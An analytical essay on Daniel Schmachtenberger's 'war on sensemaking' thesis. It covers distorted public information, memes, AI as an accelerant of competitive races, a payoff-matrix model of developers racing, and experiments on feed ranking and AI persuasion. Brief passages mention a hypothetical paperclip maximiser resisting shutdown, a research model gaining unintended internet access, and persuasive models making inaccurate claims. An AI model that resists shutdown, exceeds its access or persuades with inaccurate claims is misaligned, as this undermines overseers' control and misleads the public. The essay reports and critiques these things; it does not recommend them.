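# Daniel Schmachtenberger's "war on sensemaking" thesis and the role it gives to AI

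## The 2019 talk: why public information misleads

Daniel Schmachtenberger set out his "war on sensemaking" thesis in a 2019 talk of the same name. He argues that competition for money, power and attention distorts public information, so societies make increasingly consequential choices with a worsening understanding of reality.

Schmachtenberger works on social philosophy. Helena's short profile, *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, lists catastrophic risk, the collapse of civilisations and collective action problems among his interests. In 2019 he was director of research and development at the company Neurohacker Collective, and he later became a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public dialogue. Rebel Wisdom released the talk, *The War on Sensemaking*, on 19 August 2019. Rebel Wisdom was a British media platform for long filmed conversations, run by the former Channel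 4 News journalist David Fuller and the meditation teacher Alexander Beiner, who have since shut it down. Conversational Leadership's web page *The War on Sensemaking* lists five films in the series, two from 2019 and three from 2020. Schmachtenberger speaks in all but the third, which features the writer Jamie Wheal.

A few terms recur throughout. Sensemaking means forming a picture of the world good enough to base choices on, alone or as a society. (The organisational theorist Karl Weick brought the word into his field in the 1970s. Whether Rebel Wisdom took it from him is unclear; the blogger behind Drossbucket looked briefly for a link and did not find much.) The information ecology is Schmachtenberger's name for all the sources from which people draw information, from advertisers to neighbours, seen as an environment that can be polluted. In a rivalrous dynamic, one party can gain at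 the expense of others or of what they share. Rivalry among many parties can become a multipolar trap, in which each competitor does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off. If one newspaper gains readers with alarming headlines, its competitors have a reason to copy it, and every reader ends up with worse news.

The metacrisis is the claim that the major global risks share underlying causes, so trying to solve them one by one fails. The idea has had a mixed reception. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* called the concept suspect, but admitted to having no informed view of it.

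### The argument

Schmachtenberger opens Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking* by complaining that he knows of no source that offers much signal and little noise across many subjects. To explain why, he distinguishes three tests of a statement. A statement is truthful if it matches what the speaker believes. Lying, omission and slanted emphasis all fail this test. It is true if it matches a reality that others can verify. An honest speaker who has reasoned badly can still fail this second test. It is representative if it gives a fair picture of the whole.

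Schmachtenberger's most original test is representativeness, because honest and accurate statements can fail it. A company can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so investors often pay for large clinical trials of drugs but rarely of herbs. Even if every trial is sound, someone who reads them all may conclude that drugs work better than herbs simply because more drugs were tested. This is a fair point, though the missing trials are no evidence that herbs work either. He gives a better example in the sequel, Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking II*. Carbon dioxide harms coral through warming and acidification, but fertiliser runoff and overfishing harm it too. A campaign that mentions only carbon dioxide could lead people to absorb the gas by growing more plants with more fertiliser, which would kill the coral faster.

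Recognizing that a set of facts is unrepresentative requires already having some idea of the whole. Schmachtenberger acknowledges this when he asks whether he has "some sense of what the actual territory is", but he offers no way to get that sense without relying on the same sources.

Schmachtenberger traces the distortion to conflicting interests. Someone watching rabbits and birds learns from signals the animals mostly don't intend to send, but people can choose what to signal. When a speaker's interests diverge from the listener's, the listener cannot tell whether a statement reflects reality or the speaker's plans. He compares this to poker, where the player who convinces the others that he has the best hand wins, so every player has a reason to mislead. Often, withholding information is enough. A cancer researcher may hide a breakthrough from everyone else working on the disease because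 the company paying for the work needs to profit from the intellectual property. He sees the same pattern within institutions that are supposed to cooperate, such as when two intelligence agencies compete for the same secret budget. He does not think abolishing markets would help, since communist and fascist states also produced disinformation.

The poker and cancer research examples both need qualifying. In poker one player's gain is another's loss, but most trade benefits both sides, and a seller who depends on repeat customers can lose them by lying. Schmachtenberger allows for some of this when he calls markets "at least partially if not mostly rivalrous". Patent law requires the cancer researcher to publish an invention in exchange for a monopoly on it. The incentive to withhold is strongest before the application, and for failed experiments and know-how that no patent covers, which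 still amounts to a good deal of useful knowledge.

Schmachtenberger also describes the contest as unequal. A company wants to do its customers' sensemaking for them so that it can influence what they choose. It can hire researchers, test many versions of an advertisement and draw on psychology, while the customer gives the matter a few distracted seconds. If the company earns more the longer a customer keeps coming back, addiction is its most profitable result. Artificial intelligence enters the thesis here, four years before he described it as speeding up destructive competition in general. Social media platforms record what users click and where the mouse hovers, and use AI to choose what each person sees next. Borrowing from Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, he compares this to playing chess against a machine that easily beats Garry Kasparov, except that the user does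 not know a game is on. He says the platforms show people inflammatory material because it keeps them on the site, not because the platforms want to make anyone an extremist.

The chess comparison is loose. The computer that defeated Kasparov in 1997 searched through possible moves in a game with fixed rules, while a ranking system predicts behaviour from past behaviour, and the user can stop at any time. The comparison does convey the imbalance of effort between the system and the user. Researchers have since run experiments on how much ranking changes what people believe.

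Schmachtenberger then turns from people who distort information for their own ends to ideas that spread without any such plan. He uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's concept of the meme, a unit of culture that copies itself from mind to mind. He argues that memes last because they win and hold followers, largely regardless of whether they are true. His main example is Christianity, in which believers who took from Jesus a quiet, contemplative life made few converts, while those who went on missions and crusades made many. So a teaching of forgiveness was eventually used to justify the Inquisition.

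A successful idea also tends to come with what Schmachtenberger calls protector memes, beliefs that discourage people from questioning it. In his religious example, believers are taught that doubt comes from the devil and that doubters go to hell, and the community that looks after the sick and the poor will disown whoever leaves. He sees the same thing in secular groups, where members punish dissent with labels such as "conspiracy theorist" or "anti-vaxxer", and where people give up their own judgment to stay near the centre of the group. He presents his account of how hell grew worse over the centuries as the type of thing that could happen, and says that others know the history better.

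Schmachtenberger argues that technology makes all this urgent. Deception is as old as warfare, but population and the impact of each person have both grown, so humanity now makes "more and more consequential choices with worse and worse sense making". A pesticide, for example, goes into use after short trials. Years later regulators find it is poisonous and ban it, and the replacement looks safer mainly because it has had less time to do visible harm. He expects the same incentives to produce irreversible errors with gene editing or AI.

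It is hard to dispute that choices have become more consequential. Schmachtenberger also claims that sensemaking has become worse, but he gives no measurement of the decline and no date at which sensemaking was better. His argument does not need this claim, because if the power to act grows faster than the understanding that guides it, the danger rises even when understanding improves every year.

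### Do half of medical papers turn out wrong?

Schmachtenberger supports his distrust of expert sources with one of the talk's few numbers. He says that "something like 50%" of articles in leading peer-reviewed journals, such as the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), turn out to be mostly inaccurate five years later. He likens that to a coin toss but doesn't name a study to support the figure.

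JAMA itself had published a test of whether highly cited clinical findings hold up, Ioannidis's *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005). It covered the 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures that had appeared between 1990 and 2003 in three major general medical journals or in leading specialty journals and had been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 43 were randomised trials. For each study, Ioannidis looked for other research on the same question that was of comparable size or larger, or better controlled. He called a study contradicted if it had claimed a benefit and the other research found none. He called its effect "initially stronger" if the later reduction in risk was half the original or less, or if the benefit turned out to be short-lived or limited in scope. He then did the same for 49 less-cited studies, matched by journal,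 year and design.

| Result of the comparison | Highly cited studies | Less-cited studies |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 7 | 2 |
| Initially stronger effect | 7 | 8 |
| Replicated | 20 | 20 |
| Largely unchallenged | 11 | 8 |
| No claim of benefit in the first place | 4 | 11 |

Of the 45 highly cited studies that claimed a benefit, 16 per cent were wrong by this standard and another 16 per cent exaggerated the benefit. Leaving out the 11 that nobody had properly retested raises the combined share to 14 of 34, or 41 per cent. This is the closest the data come to Schmachtenberger's figure, but half of those 14 treatments still worked, only less well or less widely than the first report suggested. The less-cited studies did no worse, as 10 of the 38 with a positive finding were wrong or exaggerated.

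Five of the six highly cited studies without randomisation were later contradicted or found to have exaggerated their effects, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. In the best-known case, a study of 48,470 nurses suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause prevented heart disease, but a randomised trial of 16,608 women later found that it raised the risk. The randomised trials that were contradicted or exaggerated tended to be small. A reader can therefore do much better than a coin toss by checking whether the researchers assigned treatments at random and how many patients they had. This counts against the despairing tone of the talk's opening, because the reliability of medical studies varies in ways an outsider can learn to recognise.

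Ioannidis studied only clinical interventions, so his counts don't cover psychology or the other fields in which researchers have failed to reproduce published findings, a problem that Schmachtenberger also raises. They also don't affect the herb example, because even if every trial in the sample had been correct, the medical literature would still over-represent treatments that somebody can sell. The 50 per cent figure is too high on this evidence, but the argument about representativeness doesn't depend on it.

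### Memes without memetics

The website Conversational Leadership recommends the talk but calls memetics pseudoscience, so its author substitutes "idea or belief" whenever Schmachtenberger says "meme". Whether that works depends on how much of Schmachtenberger's argument relies on the analogy with genes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) reports that memetics never became well established among scientists, and sets out the main objections to its analogy between genes and ideas. Genes make near-exact copies of themselves, and ideas mostly do not. A guest who enjoys a sponge cake and bakes a similar one at home has probably worked out the recipe from general knowledge of baking, or used one they already had. A gene copy also descends from a single parent copy, whereas a person may come to believe in God after meeting dozens of believers, with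 no one of them as the source. It is also hard to say where one idea ends and another begins, since nobody can learn the theory of relativity without a good deal of other physics.

Sperber (2000) takes the point about copying furthest in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*. He argues that very similar versions of a song or story can form an unbroken causal chain without one being copied from another, because people with similar minds and habits may reconstruct something similar from a hint. In his view, a theory of culture has to explain cultural stability, but memetics assumes it.

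The philosopher Daniel Dennett, replying in defense of memes, loosens the definition so that a meme is any "way" of doing or making something that people pass on with reasonable fidelity. He also suggests that some cultural traits may be true replicators even if many are not. These replies preserve the term but remove most of what made the comparison with genes informative.

Schmachtenberger's argument does not need the theory of memes. Research on cultural evolution that does not assume memes has found support for several biases in how people learn from one another, and two of them could fill the same role in his argument. People tend to copy whoever has prestige and to adopt whatever most of their group already believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1998 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which the second tendency, conformist bias, keeps a common belief common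 even though individuals are bad at copying it. That is close to his remark about people giving up their judgment to the centre of the group. Protector memes can just as easily be described as threats and social penalties, which need no theory of replication.

The general claim that truth has little to do with which ideas spread is weaker. The encyclopedia points out that the same progress of a scientific theory can be described as the victory of a selfish meme or as scientists choosing the theory that explains more. Where only a few solutions to a practical problem work, people keep arriving at them. Building a bridge can expose a false belief about bridges, but nothing similar exposes a false belief about the afterlife. Schmachtenberger's mechanism is most convincing for untested beliefs that bring people friends or status and do them no harm if wrong. Much of politics is like that, but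 engineering and much of medicine are not.

### Is information an ecology?

The other borrowed concept, the ecosystem, has been criticized less for inaccuracy than for what it leads people to overlook. In *Information in the ecosystem* (2017), Norris and Suomela examine how librarians and data specialists use the metaphor, and worry that it makes human arrangements look natural. Ecologists do not ask whether an owl ought to eat a mouse, and Norris and Suomela quote the programmer Richard Stallman's warning that to call a human community an ecosystem "implies the absence of ethical judgment". They also object that the language of nature hides the metal and electricity that information systems consume. Crooked Timber's *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022) argues that the metaphor hides the control that a single owner typically has over the software, services and hardware that technology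 companies call an ecosystem, as Google does with everything attached to Android.

Stallman's warning mostly doesn't apply to Schmachtenberger, who talks about pollution far more than about ecosystems. Pollution implies that someone is to blame, and he tells his listeners to think of a small lie as litter thrown from a car window, which is a judgment rather than a neutral observation. The ecosystem metaphor also has serious users. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, presents its researcher Alicia Wanless as an "information ecologist" who tries to map the whole system, while most analysts study small pieces. Norris and Suomela themselves conclude that the metaphor is useful as well as dangerous.

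The complaint about ownership is harder to answer. Schmachtenberger says that information pollution is more widespread than industrial pollution because everybody produces it, and his example is endorsing a friend's bad book out of kindness. This spreads the blame across everyone, even though a single company can rank the feed that millions of people see. His own account of unequal contests instead implicates a handful of firms with the staff and data to shape what others see. Talk of an "intact" information ecology also suggests a healthy state that somebody has damaged, yet he traces deception back at least to Sun Tzu.

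Schmachtenberger also calls this problem an externality, the economic term for a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. A speaker who misleads keeps the benefit, while everyone who later relies on the statement shares the loss, so there will be more misleading speech than the public would choose. In these terms, the claim doesn't assume that public information was once reliable, and it allows that some speakers do far more harm than others.

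## The 2023 conversations: AI as an accelerant of destructive competition

### From propaganda to Moloch

When a speaker gains by misleading people, competitors soon do the same. The Consilience Project applies this to governments and political parties in an article on information warfare. Each side builds troll farms and networks of automated accounts, and the project expects this arms race to end in mutually assured destruction, as a nuclear one would. Nobody on any side could then find out what is true, and people could no longer use language to cooperate.

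The project argues that a government cannot deceive only its enemies. Large-scale deception needs large organisations, whose staff have careers to protect. During the Cold War, it says, staff at both the CIA and the KGB misled their own colleagues about how well their campaigns were going. Leaders then cannot trust their officials, or independent experts, who have lived with the same propaganda all their lives. Checking facts helps only a little, because a leak can be true and still, in the terms of the 2019 talk, unrepresentative. The emails that Russian intelligence stole from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman in 2016 did their damage because they were largely genuine.

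The nuclear comparison is weak because the prospect of collapse deters hardly anyone from using propaganda. A government holds back from launching a missile because it expects a known enemy to retaliate within the hour. Propaganda wears down public trust over years, and nobody can tell which campaign did the damage. The project's main historical example, the Soviet Union, also lasted almost seventy years and had severe economic problems. Overfishing is a closer comparison, since each boat gains a little now and the whole fleet shares the loss.

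The best-known essay on situations like this is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for everything destructive in industrial society. In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. The other 999 have the same reason to switch theirs off, so they end up with a polluted lake that none of them wanted.

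### Why AI would make the competition worse

Schmachtenberger brought AI into this argument in two long conversations in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March he spoke with Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes films about game theory. *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* starts from Alexander's metaphor and ends with a call for cooperation on AI. In May he talked for more than three hours with Nate Hagens, an educator who describes the world economy as a "superorganism" that has to keep growing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* develops the argument at greater length.

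Schmachtenberger starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that most of the goals institutions reward are narrow, covering a few measurable results for a limited group over a short time. His example is an anti-hunger organisation whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. It can raise that number with fertilisers and pesticides that ruin soil and kill pollinators, and if it refuses, it may not survive. He thinks longer lists of targets would not solve the problem. Even if inequality and carbon emissions were targets alongside GDP, a powerful enough optimiser would still sacrifice whatever the list left out. He uses the word "wisdom" for the ability to see what the list leaves out.

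He draws too strong a conclusion from this, because a longer list can be much better than a short one even if it is incomplete. A target that includes carbon will miss something, but it should do less harm to the climate than one that ignores carbon. How much the omissions matter depends on how powerful the optimiser is.

Schmachtenberger uses chess to show how powerful AI could be. He tells Hagens that a Google system played itself a trillion times in three hours and then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program at the time, by "roughly 38–0" with some ties. The system was AlphaZero, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives different figures. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It trained for nine hours on 44 million games, about one 23,000th of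 a trillion, and overtook Stockfish after four hours. Schmachtenberger also says that programmers fed Stockfish the games of Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, but Silver and colleagues describe a program that scores positions by hand-chosen features, such as king safety, and searches about 70 million positions a second.

His basic point holds, because a program that started with only the rules did overtake the best hand-built one within a day. But his errors exaggerate the gap, and "as if it was nothing" doesn't fit a match with 72 draws. His next suggestion, to treat wars and economies as games for an AI to win, is weaker. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess and used them to simulate where each move would lead, but nobody has such rules for a war. Later AI systems did become capable in many fields, so he may have been right about the direction, but chess is poor evidence for it because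 those systems learned from enormous amounts of human text instead.

Dual-use technologies, such as rockets, have both civilian and military applications. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni-use" because it can improve nearly every other technology. It can help design drones, drugs, propaganda and the chips that run better AI, whereas owning a nuclear weapon doesn't make anyone better at bioengineering. A system that searches for medicines can also search for poisons, so a company that builds one to cure cancer makes chemical weapons easier for others to develop. This assumes that the ability spreads. He gives reasons to expect that, including reverse engineering, published research and companies hiring away each other's staff, but a developer can slow the spread by restricting who uses a system and for what.

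Schmachtenberger then argues that competition favours developers who think about opportunity over those who think about risk. Safety analysis takes money and time. The company that skips it reaches the market first, gains users and investors, and can spend part of the proceeds on lobbying for light regulation. A careful group may conclude that it shouldn't build the product, which leaves it with no revenue and little influence. He says those who do the safety analysis end up running "tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to". Limited liability adds to the imbalance, since a fine falls on the company while the people who made the decision keep their gains.

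Anthropic is an awkward case for Schmachtenberger's suggestion that concern about risk keeps a company small. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and by 2026 it had become one of the leading developers. Schmachtenberger had already said in 2023 that Anthropic had taken $300 million from Google and ended up in "similar dynamics". At least one insider came to agree. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Concern about risk may therefore not keep a company out of the race.

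### Is the market already a misaligned intelligence?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often use the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, a machine built to make paperclips that turns everything, including people, into more of them. Schmachtenberger says something similar already exists. An unsigned summary of the Boeree conversation, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, quotes him as calling global capitalism a superintelligence whose objective is to convert as much of the world as possible into capital. In his account, this superintelligence runs on human minds.

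Alexander had explored a related idea earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), which describes a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent business program. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and its batteries go to trucks that carry raw materials for other companies. Each step makes sense as a way to increase profit, but by the end hardly any human purpose remains.

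The comparison explains how harm can follow without anyone intending it, but a market doesn't have a single objective. Companies earn much of their money by selling people things they want, and Schmachtenberger concedes that the market would serve buyers well if they were rational and wanted only what improved their lives. He also says that communist and feudal systems damaged the environment in similar ways, which makes capitalism look like one case of a wider problem. Governments can also correct markets, whereas the paperclip maximiser frightens people because it would resist being switched off. A government can tax or ban a pollutant, and companies mostly comply. Companies do lobby against rules, but legislatures have overruled them many times.

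### An accelerant of every risk

These steps lead to Schmachtenberger's main claim about AI, that its use for ordinary human goals is "an accelerant to all of" the risks in the metacrisis, including engineered pandemics and ecological collapse. He argues that armies and companies will use AI to do more of what they already do. This would hold even if nobody ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can pursue almost any goal at least as well as people can, and might pursue goals of its own. Most people who warn about AI have AGI in mind. Schmachtenberger also takes that danger seriously, but counts it as one of the metacrisis's many risks.

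His environmental example relies on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI makes mining cheaper, deposits that were not worth digging become profitable. Hagens supports this by citing rises since 1990 of 36 per cent in energy efficiency and 63 per cent in energy use.

If efficiency means output per unit of energy, those figures imply that output grew by a factor of about 2.2 (1.36 times 1.63). Producing that much at 1990 efficiency would have taken 36 per cent more energy than people used, so the efficiency gains may have saved a great deal of energy. The paradox holds only if much of the growth happened because of those gains, and the two totals are not enough to establish that.

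A broader objection is that AI accelerates protection too. Schmachtenberger agrees that it could help cure cancers, improve crops and speed up work on fusion, and he calls himself a techno-optimist, on condition that institutions change first. Under present incentives, he expects new technology to do more harm than good. For that to be true of AI, it must accelerate harm more than protection, and he gives two reasons why it might. Achieving a defined goal is easier than making sure that doing so damages nothing else, and some damage is irreversible, so a single failure can outweigh many successes. Both reasons are reasonable, but much protective work also consists of narrow, measurable goals, such as finding a flaw in software or spotting a new virus early, and AI should be good at those.

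The claim is also hard to disprove. If AI accelerates everything, a new cyberattack and a new vaccine both count as evidence for it. Schmachtenberger argues elsewhere in the Hagens conversation that developers could forecast side effects far better than they do, and that they claim ignorance because it is convenient. By the same standard, he could say which harms he expects to outgrow which protections, and by when. He doesn't, so the claim is more useful as a reason to look for indirect effects than as a prediction.

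### Would two developers ever wait?

In *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, NonZeroSumJames calls Schmachtenberger a key proponent of the idea of the metacrisis and describes the metacrisis as "a massive coordination problem". The race between AI developers can be simplified to a two-player coordination problem in which each developer either waits until its system is safer or races ahead. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Schmachtenberger. A higher number is a better result for that developer.

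| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have preferred the 3 each they could have had if both had waited.

Now suppose an inspector can verify who is racing, and every racer receives a penalty of 2. If the other player waits, racing yields 2 and waiting yields 3. If the other player races, racing yields 0 and waiting yields 1. Waiting is now better whatever the other player does. If the inspector catches only some racers, waiting remains better only if the expected penalty exceeds 1, so the chance of detection must be greater than half.

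The trap also depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Suppose the developers believe that a reckless winner would suffer the catastrophe too, so racing alone is worth only 2.5 to them. Each would then wait if it were confident that the other would wait, and reassurance could replace a penalty. Schmachtenberger describes nuclear deterrence as an arrangement of this kind, in which "winning equals losing". Whether AI developers are in the first game or the second depends largely on how dangerous they think their own work is.

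Schmachtenberger thinks these traps can be escaped. He tells Hagens that agreement is a way out, but that agreements between countries are hard to enforce because no police force backs them. Boeree later made a more hopeful version of the point in a TED talk. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ted talk on moloch and ai*, she said that past treaties show people can escape such traps. Treaties have a mixed record, which fits Schmachtenberger's point about enforcement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside, so countries that refused to join lost trade. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

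Schmachtenberger's main example of the AI race is OpenAI, which he describes as a safety nonprofit that became a "wholly-owned subsidiary of Microsoft". In fact, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and Microsoft was a large investor without control. The error makes his case look simpler than it was, because an ordinary subsidiary would race to make profits for its parent. OpenAI raced even though its board had no duty to make a profit. This supports his view that competition draws in people with good intentions, but it weakens his emphasis on the legal duty to shareholders.

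In the autumn of 2026, two developers did pause some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

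If the simple version of the race claim were right, neither company would have paused without a treaty. But both pauses were short. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work done in the meantime. It suggests that developers will pause when they lose little by doing so, but leaves open whether any of them would pause if it meant losing the lead.

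The White House has meanwhile taken a step towards verification. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord on AI with companies, consisting of voluntary commitments (described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make it easier to see who is cutting corners. But the accord is voluntary and has no counterpart to the penalty of 2, and all six companies are American. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Such an agreement would be much closer to what the example requires.

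### The third attractor

An enforcer strong enough to stop all destructive competition would be dangerous too. Schmachtenberger sees two likely futures, which he calls attractors because present trends pull the world towards them. In one, competing groups keep their independence and their competition ends in catastrophe. In the other, a government or an AI system gains enough power to prevent that catastrophe, but nobody can then check its mistakes or remove it if it becomes corrupt. He wants a third attractor, with enough global coordination to prevent disasters and enough checks and balances to prevent tyranny.

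Schmachtenberger wants AI to help large numbers of people deliberate and decide together, much as the printing press made modern democracy possible. He rejects an "AI overlord" of any kind. In this he disagrees with Alexander, whose essay on Moloch ends with the hope that people will build a superintelligence that shares their values and can stop destructive competition.

He also says that AI can be built safely only if the group building increasingly general systems aims at "the thriving of all life in perpetuity", because a group with narrower aims will build a system that serves those. No company or government has ever met that standard. Taken literally, it rules out safe development by anyone who exists, and he does say that general AI cannot be built safely within capitalism and competition between nations. It seems more practical to require that regulators can inspect AI developers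 and shut them down, since similar oversight lets people with ordinary ambitions run nuclear power stations and airlines fairly safely.

The third attractor remains vague. Schmachtenberger mentions voting from home, digital identity, cryptographic proof of where information came from, and AI that gathers the public's views. He tells Hagens that putting the idea into practice is "a real, real tricky thing". Those tools might improve elections and news within a country, but none of them would let one country check whether another is secretly racing, or penalize it for doing so.

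## What experiments show about feeds, chatbots and public understanding

Schmachtenberger offered few measurements to support his thesis, but researchers have since tested three claims it depends on: that feeds built to hold attention distort what people see and believe, that AI makes persuasion easier but no more accurate, and that public understanding is getting worse overall. The evidence is best on feeds and most limited on whether public understanding is declining.

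### What engagement ranking shows people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One held the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what the user would reply to, share or linger on. The other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user rated the tweets from both feeds in random order.

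The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Users felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading them. Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they liked its political tweets less. This supports Schmachtenberger's point that a platform can hold people's attention with things they would not choose on reflection.

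Users' own taste explains part of the problem, though. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that users said they wanted. It was less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The study was a snapshot of paid volunteers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and it measured their feelings straight after each tweet.

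### Whether feeds change minds

Lasting effects have been harder to find. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for about three months. Some users saw posts in chronological order, some stopped seeing reshared posts, and others saw less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, but removing reshared posts reduced users' knowledge of the news.

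A later experiment suggests one reason for the null results. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, for instance. People who switched the other way did not measurably change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The Meta researchers only tested removing the algorithm, so they may have missed effects it had already had.

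About three quarters of the X users were already on the algorithmic feed, so the finding about switching it on rests on roughly 1,200 people. Neither switching the feed on nor switching it off affected hostility between the parties. A move to the right is a change of opinion, which may or may not come with a worse grasp of the facts.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted particular posts instead of the whole feed. They used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and a browser extension to move those posts up or down. The experiment covered 1,256 people over ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party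 on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals nearly include zero. Anger and sadness changed while people scrolled, but the researchers found no difference in emotions afterwards.

In a much larger follow-up, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. They found a similar small effect, with the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowing by 1.5 degrees on average. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation, but the change is still small because polarisation rises slowly.

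Two of their other results matter more for the thesis. The first is that one ranking added posts from 95 credible news sources, until news made up as much as 15 per cent of a feed, and people's knowledge of the news did not measurably improve. Adding good information to a feed is evidently not enough to make people better informed. The second result is that the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and slightly increased it on X. If that held for a whole platform, a company could make its feed less divisive without losing much business, and competition would be a weaker excuse than Schmachtenberger's account suggests. Users did report slightly worse experiences, which might hurt a platform's business later.

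Most of these experiments measured hostility, whereas sensemaking is about having an accurate picture of the world. Someone can feel warmer towards the other party and still be wrong about inflation. There is good evidence that ranking changes what people see, some evidence that it changes their opinions, and much less evidence that it makes their beliefs less accurate.

### AI as a persuader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later,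 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Supplying a lot of information worked best. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than those simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point.

Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations the researchers found, opinions moved by an estimated 15.9 points and almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

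However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. On this evidence, a campaign gains nothing from either lying or checking its facts. That is close to Schmachtenberger's view that ideas spread largely regardless of whether they are true.

Persuasive AI is also becoming easier to run. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring system to pick the replies most likely to persuade, and with its help a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. In a second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours at £30 an hour and could win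 cash bonuses, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

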